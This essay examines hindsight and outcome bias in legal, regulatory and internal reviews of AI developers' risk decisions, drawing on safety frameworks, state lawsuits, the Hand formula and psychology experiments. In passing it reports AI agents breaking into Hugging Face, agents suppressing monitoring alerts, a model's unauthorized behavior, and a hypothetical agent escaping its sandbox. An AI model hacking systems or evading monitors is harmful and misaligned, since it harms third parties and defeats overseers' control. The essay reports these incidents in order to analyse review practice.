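# Hindsight and outcome bias in reviews of AI developers' risk decisions

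## Judging an AI risk decision after the harm is known

Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision as worse because it ended badly, even though the outcome does not change what the decision-maker knew at the time. Both can distort any judgment that uses new knowledge to assess an old decision, and AI developers now face many such judgments.

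AI developers often have to make risk decisions, choosing whether to release, test, withhold or safeguard a system while the harm it may cause is uncertain. If harm follows, a court, a regulator, an outside evaluator or the developer itself may examine the decision in a post-incident review. The reviewers know the outcome, which the people who made the decision could not have known.

Lawyers and economists call a judgment ex ante if it uses only what was knowable before the outcome, and ex post if it uses everything known since. People easily slide from one to the other. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the developer OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI had announced it as an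 "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The two descriptions don't strictly conflict, since a careful company should sometimes expect an event that has no precedent. But Bonta was making an ex ante claim, about what could have been foreseen before the attack, four months after it happened.

### What the developer decides

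Risk decisions at the largest developers start from a safety framework, a company's published rules for which risks it tests for and which safeguards it requires before proceeding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The group works from one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025).

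At Anthropic, a rival developer, staff experts write a Risk Report that describes the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and the remaining danger. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out this procedure, says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Test results are therefore rarely enough to decide the matter without human judgment.

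OpenAI described one such judgment while it was still under way. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the tighter security. In late September the company also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest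 model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

A developer can restrict access to a model or add safeguards, as well as delay it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model's capabilities had jumped, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Later that year it released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, for vetted users. In November it postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

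Each of these choices has a downside, and a planned launch date or a competitor's release makes it worse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" to both commercial release and internal use. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reported the Florida attorney general's allegation that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model to beat competitors. Even if Florida proves this, a reviewer still has to ask what OpenAI skipped because of the rush, and what that step would probably have found.

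### Who reviews the decision

People who say an AI system injured them can sue for compensation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ramakrishnan writes that courts have only recently begun to hear the first major batch of such suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents.

State governments want penalties and changed behavior as well. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, includes a negligence claim and seeks damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those the state calls risky. Regulators can also compare a company's conduct with its published account of how it complies. OpenAI (2026)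 published one in May that matches its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

Outside evaluators are a newer kind of reviewer. Anthropic has given three organizations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator in that position needs to know how a failure happened and whether it could happen again, and has less use for a finding of fault than a court does.

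The developer wants to learn too, but it also wants to keep the public's trust and may be a defendant, so the same investigation can serve as engineering work and as part of its defense. When California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, and added that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

These aims call for different standpoints. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent has to judge the decision by what could be known when it was made, while an engineer fixing a system should use every fact now available. A review made for one purpose can mislead when its verdict is used for another, which could easily happen under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promises to discuss later whether some of its decisions to use a new model inside the company "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy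 new information". That test is sensible for deciding whether to keep using the model, but it would be an unfair test of whether the staff chose well, because a fact that nobody had at the time could make a sound choice look unreasonable. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, leaving substantive outcomes aside. That protects the staff from outcome bias, but a company could follow every procedure and still judge a risk badly.

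### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The quality of a decision depends on the evidence the developer had or could have obtained, and on how sensibly it weighed that evidence against the alternatives. The outcome depends on both the decision and luck, so good and bad decisions can each have good or bad outcomes.

| | No serious harm follows | Serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable decision | The developer tests with care, releases the model, and nothing goes wrong. | The developer accepts a small, well-examined risk, and the risk comes true. A reviewer may blame it unfairly. |
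| Unreasonable decision | The developer skips an important test and gets away with it. A reviewer may be too lenient, or never look. | The developer skips the test, and the fault it would have caught does the damage. Blame is fair, though a reviewer may still excuse the decision. |

A review can unfairly blame a developer for a decision that was reasonable at the time, or leniently clear one that was unreasonable. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies of the first error, saying that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

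The second error is easier to miss. A post-incident review begins only after harm has occurred, so it usually doesn't cover the decisions in the left-hand column of the table, and a developer that took a reckless chance and got lucky may never have to explain itself. Reviewers can also be too lenient about decisions in the right-hand column. A developer that ignored a clear warning can say that everything looks obvious afterwards, and a reviewer anxious to avoid hindsight bias may believe it. Disregarding the harm altogether doesn't solve the problem, because careless decisions lead to harm more often than careful ones do. The harm is therefore some evidence about the decision, though it is hard to say how much.

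### The Hand formula

A well-known American legal test of what "reasonable" means here comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a group of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke away.

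Had the barge's owner been careless? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it failed to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

Under the formula, negligence means leaving out a precaution whose burden was smaller than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Hand put no numbers into it. He relied on what anyone working in the harbor could have known beforehand: the January days were short, wartime traffic was heavy, and tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, so somebody might well do the job carelessly. The court held that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight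 working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

A hypothetical AI developer has a model ready for release. One more round of testing would cost $20 million, including the cost of the delay, and would reliably catch a fault that could do $1 billion of harm. The staff put the probability of that harm at 1%. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million, which is less than the cost of the testing, so it is reasonable to release the model without the extra round.

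The developer releases the model and the harm occurs. A reviewer reads the same test results and decides that the probability was 5% all along. On that estimate, the expected harm is $50 million, well above the $20 million cost of testing, so the release is negligent. The reviewer and the developer agree on the cost of testing and the size of the harm, and disagree only about the probability. Any estimate above 2%, the break-even point ($20 million divided by $1 billion), is enough for the reviewer to find the developer negligent.

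The probability is also the hardest of the three numbers to check. A reviewer can estimate roughly what testing costs from the developer's accounts, and can get some idea of how large a loss to expect from the damage, but has no comparable evidence for P. The harm happened once, which is compatible with a prior probability of 1% or 5%.

Real tests can miss faults. Suppose the extra testing had only an even chance of catching the fault. Its expected benefit halves and the break-even probability rises to 4%, so a reviewer who settles on 3% should now clear the developer. The reviewer therefore also has to estimate how likely the test was to work, and knowing the outcome can distort that estimate too, because after a failure everybody knows which test would have exposed the fault, when beforehand it was one of many the developer might have paid for.

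### What makes AI decisions hard to review

Courts assessing more familiar kinds of accidents look to precedent, expert opinion and the industry's standards and customs, as an article in Lawfare explains. These usually show what careful people in that trade do, but there is little of any of them for AI developers. The United States has no single federal standard of care for AI, so courts will probably assemble one from voluntary frameworks, companies' internal policies, expert testimony and after-the-fact assessments of what precautions were possible, according to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights. The same article predicts that defendants will object that plaintiffs are holding them to standards formed in hindsight. That objection will sometimes be right, because so few standards are settled beforehand.

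What developers know also changes quickly, and their rules change with it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so a reviewer has to establish which one was in force on the day of the decision. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. After the Hugging Face attack, it made monitoring compulsory for a much wider range of work. Someone who reads the new rule first may see the old one as obvious neglect, even though OpenAI adopted the new one partly because of what it learned from the attack. California's complaint raises a similar problem by citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure is relevant to the state's claim that OpenAI's practices are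 dangerous now, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company knew in July, unless the state can show that OpenAI had earlier signs of the problem.

The developer holds most of the evidence on that point. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. Voluntary arrangements only partly solve this problem. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers "highly capable" models, a threshold that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as very high. Otherwise, the company has to arrange a review only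 if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees such decisions alongside the board, asks for one, and that review may stay private.

The prospect of review may reduce this evidence further. Public warnings and internal memos about risk help a developer act safely, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the developer foresaw the harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push for less candor as a result, though they note that developers will cite the same warnings as proof that they took the dangers seriously. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can also discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks at all, even though society depends on them to discover those risks. If a developer never ran a test, reviewers will have to guess how probable the harm was when they already know that it happened.

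## Hindsight bias and the overestimation of foreseeability

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), reports some of the first experiments on how well people who know an outcome can judge how likely it looked beforehand. Fischhoff suspected that they tend to see whatever happened as more or less inevitable, and he named this tendency "creeping determinism". Later psychologists mostly call it hindsight bias.

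### Fischhoff's experiments

Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure war, the campaign that the British began in November 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely and knew the mountains. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains and had trouble even finding them there.

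Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One group read the passage alone. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that gave one of four possible endings as fact. The British actually won, so three of those four groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, in light of the passage. In one run with 100 students, 20 to a group, the average estimates were:

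| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, twice with the war and four times with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. For all 24 endings he compared, students who read that an ending had happened gave it a higher average probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 23.4 points, for a British victory. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending called it certain. Most still thought things could have gone differently, but they thought this less likely than they would have without the final sentence.

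That isn't necessarily a mistake, because an outcome can be fair evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff accepted this, and also pointed out that nobody can say what the correct probability was for a war that happened once. So in his second experiment he asked a question with a checkable answer. He gave 80 new students the same passages with endings, and told them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. Students who could set the ending aside should have given roughly the same answers as the earlier students who never read one.

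The average probability of the reported ending was still too high in 13 of 16 cases, and the average excess was 9.2 points. This was slightly below the 10.8 points in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was weak for the war this time. The estimate for a British victory rose only from 29.4% to 29.8%, and the estimates for two of the other three endings fell. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance. Most of the effect came from the riot and therapy cases. The estimate for one ending of the riot, for example, rose from 11.3% to 24.6%.

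The third experiment is the closest to what a post-incident reviewer does. Fischhoff asked 94 students, some of whom had read an ending, to guess the answers of students at other universities who had not known the ending. In 14 of 16 cases, those who had read an ending guessed a higher probability for it than those who had not, by 8.7 points on average. For instance, students who had read that the Gurkhas won guessed that the uninformed students had given a Gurkha victory a 42.6% chance, while those who had read no ending guessed 24.5%.

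Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing the outcome affects their judgment. He acknowledged that his results also fit a slightly different reading, in which some students may have known that the outcome had influenced them but been unable to undo its effect. Either way, a reviewer can sincerely try to ignore the outcome and still overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

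### Three judgments with one name

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) explain that the term covers three different judgments. After an event, people may misremember their own forecast (memory distortion), believe that the event was bound to happen (inevitability), or believe that they could have predicted it (foreseeability).

Memory distortion can occur only when someone has made an earlier forecast. In 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

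A judge, regulator or outside evaluator normally made no forecast about the AI system under review, so this form of the bias can affect their judgment only indirectly, through witnesses. An engineer at the developer may sincerely remember being more worried about a release than they were, and the reviewer can check this only if someone recorded the engineer's risk estimate at the time.

Reviewers can easily confuse inevitability with foreseeability. Suppose investigators find a flaw in the software that was meant to keep an AI agent off the internet, and they show that any capable agent would have got through sooner or later. The escape was then close to inevitable, but whether the developer should have foreseen it depends on whether the staff could have found the flaw with reasonable effort before the release. A reviewer who concludes that the developer should have known simply because the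 escape was bound to happen has made a hindsight error, even if everything in the technical report is true.

Psychologists usually measure foreseeability by asking whether the person answering could have predicted the event, while a court asks whether a reasonable person in the developer's position should have. The first judgment probably influences the second. When Fischhoff compared his experiments, he found that people's guesses about other students closely resembled the answers people gave for themselves. A reviewer who thinks "I would have seen this coming" will likely expect a competent engineer to have seen it too.

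The three judgments can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted toward the outcome, as usual, but they rated the same outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. So a study of distorted memory is weak evidence about how a reviewer will judge foreseeability. Roese and Vohs think the three are only partly separate and describe the evidence for the division as still sparse.

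### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Hindsight bias seems to begin as ordinary learning. When people hear how something turned out, they connect the outcome with what they already know, and facts that fit it become easier to recall than facts that don't. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which people read about a romantic encounter that, in some versions, ended in rape. A week later, the people who had read that ending misremembered earlier details of the story in ways that fit it.

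Knowing the outcome also changes which facts look important. Fischhoff had his students rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 for those who read no ending. The British victory presumably made it look like the moment when the army learned to fight in the mountains. In the second experiment, students who tried to ignore the ending showed a similar pattern. They believed they would have seen the importance of such facts without knowing how the war ended.

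A reviewer reading a developer's files after an incident is likely to overestimate how foreseeable it was, because one message now stands out among hundreds that looked mildly worrying at the time. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, similarly wrote of the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings beforehand.

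People then build a causal story out of the facts that now stand out, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which participants read about a fictional battle between Hutu and Tutsi forces and learned that the Hutu won. Some also read that the Hutu had better troop discipline, and they overestimated how likely a Hutu victory would have seemed to someone who didn't know the result. Others read only that the Hutu had begun the battle by marching west, which doesn't explain the victory, and they showed no bias. When the reported winner was the side with worse discipline, the bias reversed, and participants thought someone who didn't know the result would have expected the other side to win.

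If knowing the outcome biases reviewers mainly by leading them to an explanation, a good technical investigation could make the bias worse, since its purpose is to find the cause. Negligence arguments could do the same. Roese and Vohs report that imagining a different outcome tends to weaken hindsight bias, but that imagining a specific change that would have produced it ("if she had trained harder, she would have won") tends to strengthen the bias when the change offers a satisfying explanation of what went wrong. Under the Hand formula, the plaintiff has to name a precaution that the developer left out and show that it would have prevented the harm. Courts can reasonably require this, but to assess the argument a reviewer has to imagine the kind of specific change that tends to strengthen the bias.

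Hindsight bias depends on how easily people can explain an outcome, as well as on what the explanation says. In several studies, people who had to think of two reasons for what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of ten. Ten reasons are hard to find, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been less predictable than it seemed. A vivid presentation can increase the bias. When Roese and colleagues described a traffic accident to people using either a computer animation or text with a diagram, the animation more than doubled the bias.

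Reviewers who try to put the outcome aside have to reconstruct their earlier view, but the outcome has already changed their memory and their explanation of what caused the events. They are likely to start from what they now believe and adjust too little. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 meters high, learns that it is 324, and later reconstructs the original guess as 200.

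Hindsight bias also affects people's memory of when an outcome came to seem likely. Fessel, Epstude and Roese had people watch or read about an event as it unfolded and say at several points how likely a certain ending was. After learning the ending, people remembered quite accurately how their confidence had grown, but they remembered each increase as coming earlier than it did. The events in this experiment lasted less than a minute, so the finding may not carry over to a release that took months to prepare. If it does, it matters for nearly every post-incident review, because reviewers ask when the developer first had enough evidence to act.

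Reviewers may also pass the bias on to their readers. The dissertation *I knew it all along* reports that more biased writers produced more distorted accounts of an event, and that reading such an account could increase the reader's bias. A court that relies on an incident report may therefore pick up some of the report writer's hindsight bias.

### Rival accounts

Psychologists don't fully agree on how hindsight bias arises. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) concluded in *Hindsight Bias* that no single theory explained all the findings, probably because several processes are at work.

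Fischhoff originally thought that people absorb the outcome immediately and without noticing. Some later results fit this poorly. In one experiment, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, hindsight bias appeared when participants had to keep a two-digit number in mind but not an eight-digit one. If absorbing the outcome took no effort, the longer number shouldn't have made a difference. But participants were rehearsing the numbers both when they learned the answer and when they tried to recall their own, so it isn't clear which of the two the longer number disrupted. Other researchers found that the bias disappeared when they discredited the answer they had given participants, which suggests that the outcome doesn't simply erase what people thought before.

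A related theory is that the old judgment and the new information both stay in memory and compete. That would explain why people who heard the correct answer three times were more biased than people who heard it once. It also predicts that the bias will shrink as people forget the answer, and one study found less bias after a week than immediately. Roese and Vohs, however, cite studies of the O. J. Simpson verdict and the Clinton impeachment in which the bias grew with time. The results probably differ because people forget trivia answers but remember how a famous trial ended. A serious AI incident is more like the trial, so the bias is unlikely to fade if a reviewer waits a year.

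Other researchers regard hindsight bias as a side effect of learning something useful. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) followed up an earlier finding that people misremember their estimates after learning the true values of similar objects, even if they never learn the true value of the object they estimated. In that earlier work, the bias appeared together with better estimates of new objects. On this view, whatever a reviewer learns about how AI agents fail will also bias their judgment of what the developer knew.

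People may also have motives for hindsight bias, since they like the world to be orderly and like to think well of themselves. Roese and Vohs suggest that, because of self-esteem, people who were in control of a situation that went badly tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. If that is right, a developer's internal review could understate how foreseeable an incident was, and a regulator's review could overstate it. Motives can't be the whole explanation, because Fischhoff's students had nothing at stake in a war of 1814, yet many of them were biased about an ending that never occurred.

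Part of the effect may come from how people understand the task. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged the same events more than once, sometimes told to use what they now knew and sometimes told to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. Two weeks later, they were all told to judge as if they didn't know it. Those whose last judgment in the main study had used the outcome gave it an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% among those who had last tried to judge without it. So the order of a reviewer's tasks might matter, and someone who has just spent a month explaining why a system failed may struggle to say how the risk looked beforehand.

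### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found effects of similar size. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies, found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, and described the effect as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 on a different scale, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). The 1991 correlation converts to a *d* of about 0.35.

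If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. The two groups' answers therefore overlap a great deal. The 0.39 is also an average, and the effect differs between kinds of study. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that general-knowledge questions, such as the height of a building, can produce an unusually large effect, and those questions have little in common with a release decision.

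Even a modest shift in the estimated probability of harm can decide a negligence case if the estimate is close to the threshold. In the earlier example of a $20 million round of testing, the staff put the probability of harm at 1%, and anything above 2% would have made the release negligent. Fischhoff calculated that reading an ending multiplied the odds his students gave it by 1.96 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. Multiplying the odds of a 1% risk by 1.96 gives a probability of about 1.9%, just below the threshold, while 3.5 gives about 3.4%, which would make the release negligent. This is an extrapolation, because the least likely ending in his experiment started at 6.3%. But he found that the multiplier tended to be larger for less likely endings, so the average of 1.96 may be too low for rare disasters.

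Many reviewers will be experts, and the meta-analyses disagree about whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, while Guilbault and colleagues, who according to Roese and Vohs used a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation. In a study of baseball players that Roese and Vohs regard as especially well designed, players swung real bats at a simulated ball, predicted where each hit would land, saw the result, and then tried to recall their predictions. Experts' memories shifted less than novices' did.

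However, that study measured memory distortion, the form of the bias that matters least to an outside reviewer. Roese and Vohs hypothesize that expertise could make the foreseeability form worse, because experts can explain what happened more easily and may mistake that ease for predictability. They also expect experts to do best in fields with frequent, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting, and worse in fields without it, such as judging or clinical psychology. Reviewing AI incidents surely belongs in the second group, because serious incidents are few and a reviewer who estimates that a disaster had a 5% chance of happening never finds out whether the estimate was right.

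### Replications

Researchers have recently repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and got conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran it with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average *d* of 0.60, considerably larger than the average in either meta-analysis. In a separate study with 608 people, they repeated an experiment on predictions about the future, taken from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), and found an effect of 0.40.

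Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the second experiment as a preregistered study with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was only 0.12. The uncertainty range they report, 0.07 to 0.37, isn't centered on 0.12 and may contain a misprint, so it is not a safe basis for judging whether the effect differs from zero. They conclude that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability.

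The two teams used the same basic design, so the difference in their results needs another explanation. Sample size accounts for only part of it. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff's design suggests, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would almost always detect the 0.60 effect that Chen and colleagues found, but would miss an effect of 0.39 more than a quarter of the time. Translation or careless reading may also have weakened the effect, since a participant who skips the sentence giving the outcome can't be biased by it. A real difference between countries seems less likely because Roese and Vohs report the bias in people around the world. Seda and colleagues found no link between the bias and symptoms of depression.

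A public list of replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper includes a second failure, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto's title and reported result are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that both probably describe the same Brazilian project, which would leave only one failure. That failure is a good reason to doubt that the effect always appears, or is always as large as in Chen and colleagues' sample, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it exists, since the meta-analyses and the larger replication all found it.

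Fischhoff is not a neutral judge of this research, but he reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis, patent decisions, courts and safety engineering. He thinks helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce the bias, and that simply warning them about it has no discernible effect.

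## Outcome bias and moral luck

In the earlier example of a $20 million round of testing, the reviewer and the developer disagreed about how probable the harm had been. Suppose instead that both accept the staff's estimate of 1%, which makes the release reasonable under the Hand formula, and then the harm happens. If the reviewer thinks worse of the release than they would have if nothing had gone wrong, they are showing outcome bias. Hindsight bias can't be the reason, because their estimate of the probability hasn't changed.

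Real reviewers may well have both biases at once, but they can also have a good reason to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that a reviewer often doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew. To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to tell people everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and vary only the outcome.

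### Baron and Hershey's experiments

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases to read. In one, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate, and the operation succeeded. Another of the 15 cases was identical except that the man died. The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

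The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 higher. Students rated the two decisions in a pair equally 46% of the time, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When their ratings differed, they rated the decision with the good outcome higher almost five times as often as the one with the bad outcome.

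Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated decisions with good outcomes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The students may have treated the 8% as only an average and suspected that this patient was a worse risk than most, which a good physician would have noticed. Baron and Hershey's gambling experiment avoids this problem, because a fair roulette wheel decided the results and nobody could know more than the odds. Forty people rated choices such as turning down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, that choice scored 7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. The average gap across four such pairs was 9.9 points. Ratings also depended on how a rejected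 gamble would have turned out. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

One explanation for outcome bias is that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, much as Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts were relevant. When a patient dies, the risk of death seems a stronger objection to surgery. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 students how important the arguments for and against each decision were. The outcome shifted their answers in the expected direction when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or in cases about diagnostic tests, so attention explains only part of the bias.

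The bias also affects whom people trust. In the last experiment, students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both. A red card paid each of them $20. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colors and then switched to an ordinary deck. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. These reactions are backwards, because a red card from the unknown deck is evidence that it holds many red cards. A classmate who won the first draw therefore had a reason to stay with that deck, and one who lost it was right to switch.

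### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of the bias precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case in a preregistered study with 692 people recruited online. This time each person read only one ending, as a real reviewer would, so nobody could copy an earlier rating or notice that only the ending differed. Before rating the decision, participants had to state correctly that 8% of patients died from the operation.

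| Who decided, and when the study ran | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect size (*d*) was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. The 1988 ratings give 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against direct comparison because the designs differ. They also used only one scenario, which may produce an unusually strong effect. Even so, the effect is large for a case in which everyone knew the risk.

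Failure also lowered the physician's rating more than the patient's, although the two received equal ratings when the operation succeeded. An AI developer is more like the physician, since it takes risks on behalf of other people. If the pattern holds outside medicine, reviewers will be especially prone to outcome bias when they judge a release.

The replication contradicts the original on whether people think the outcome should count. Only 44 people said that it definitely or probably should not, and they still showed the bias, with an effect of 0.64. Nearly everyone else was neutral or thought that it should count. These people may have been defending a rating they had just given, or may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which do matter. But if they meant what they said, asking reviewers to be fair won't be enough to prevent the bias, because many people think it is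 fair to judge a decision by its outcome.

Participants in Aiyer and colleagues' study also held the decision-maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale), which is surprising if one expects people to look for someone responsible when things go wrong. After a success, they were more inclined to think that most people would have made the same choice (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). In an exploratory analysis, only this belief about what others would do helped to explain the bias, accounting for about 15% of it. That could still matter for AI developers, because the industry has few settled standards and a reviewer has to estimate what a careful competitor would have done.

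Neither study included a group that read no ending, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from failure lowering the rating and how much from success raising it.

### Expert reviewers

Professionals might be harder to sway than students and online volunteers. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. The researchers paired each real case with an invented version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anesthesiologist saw only one version of a case, did not know the purpose of the study, and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

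Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. Injury severity made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

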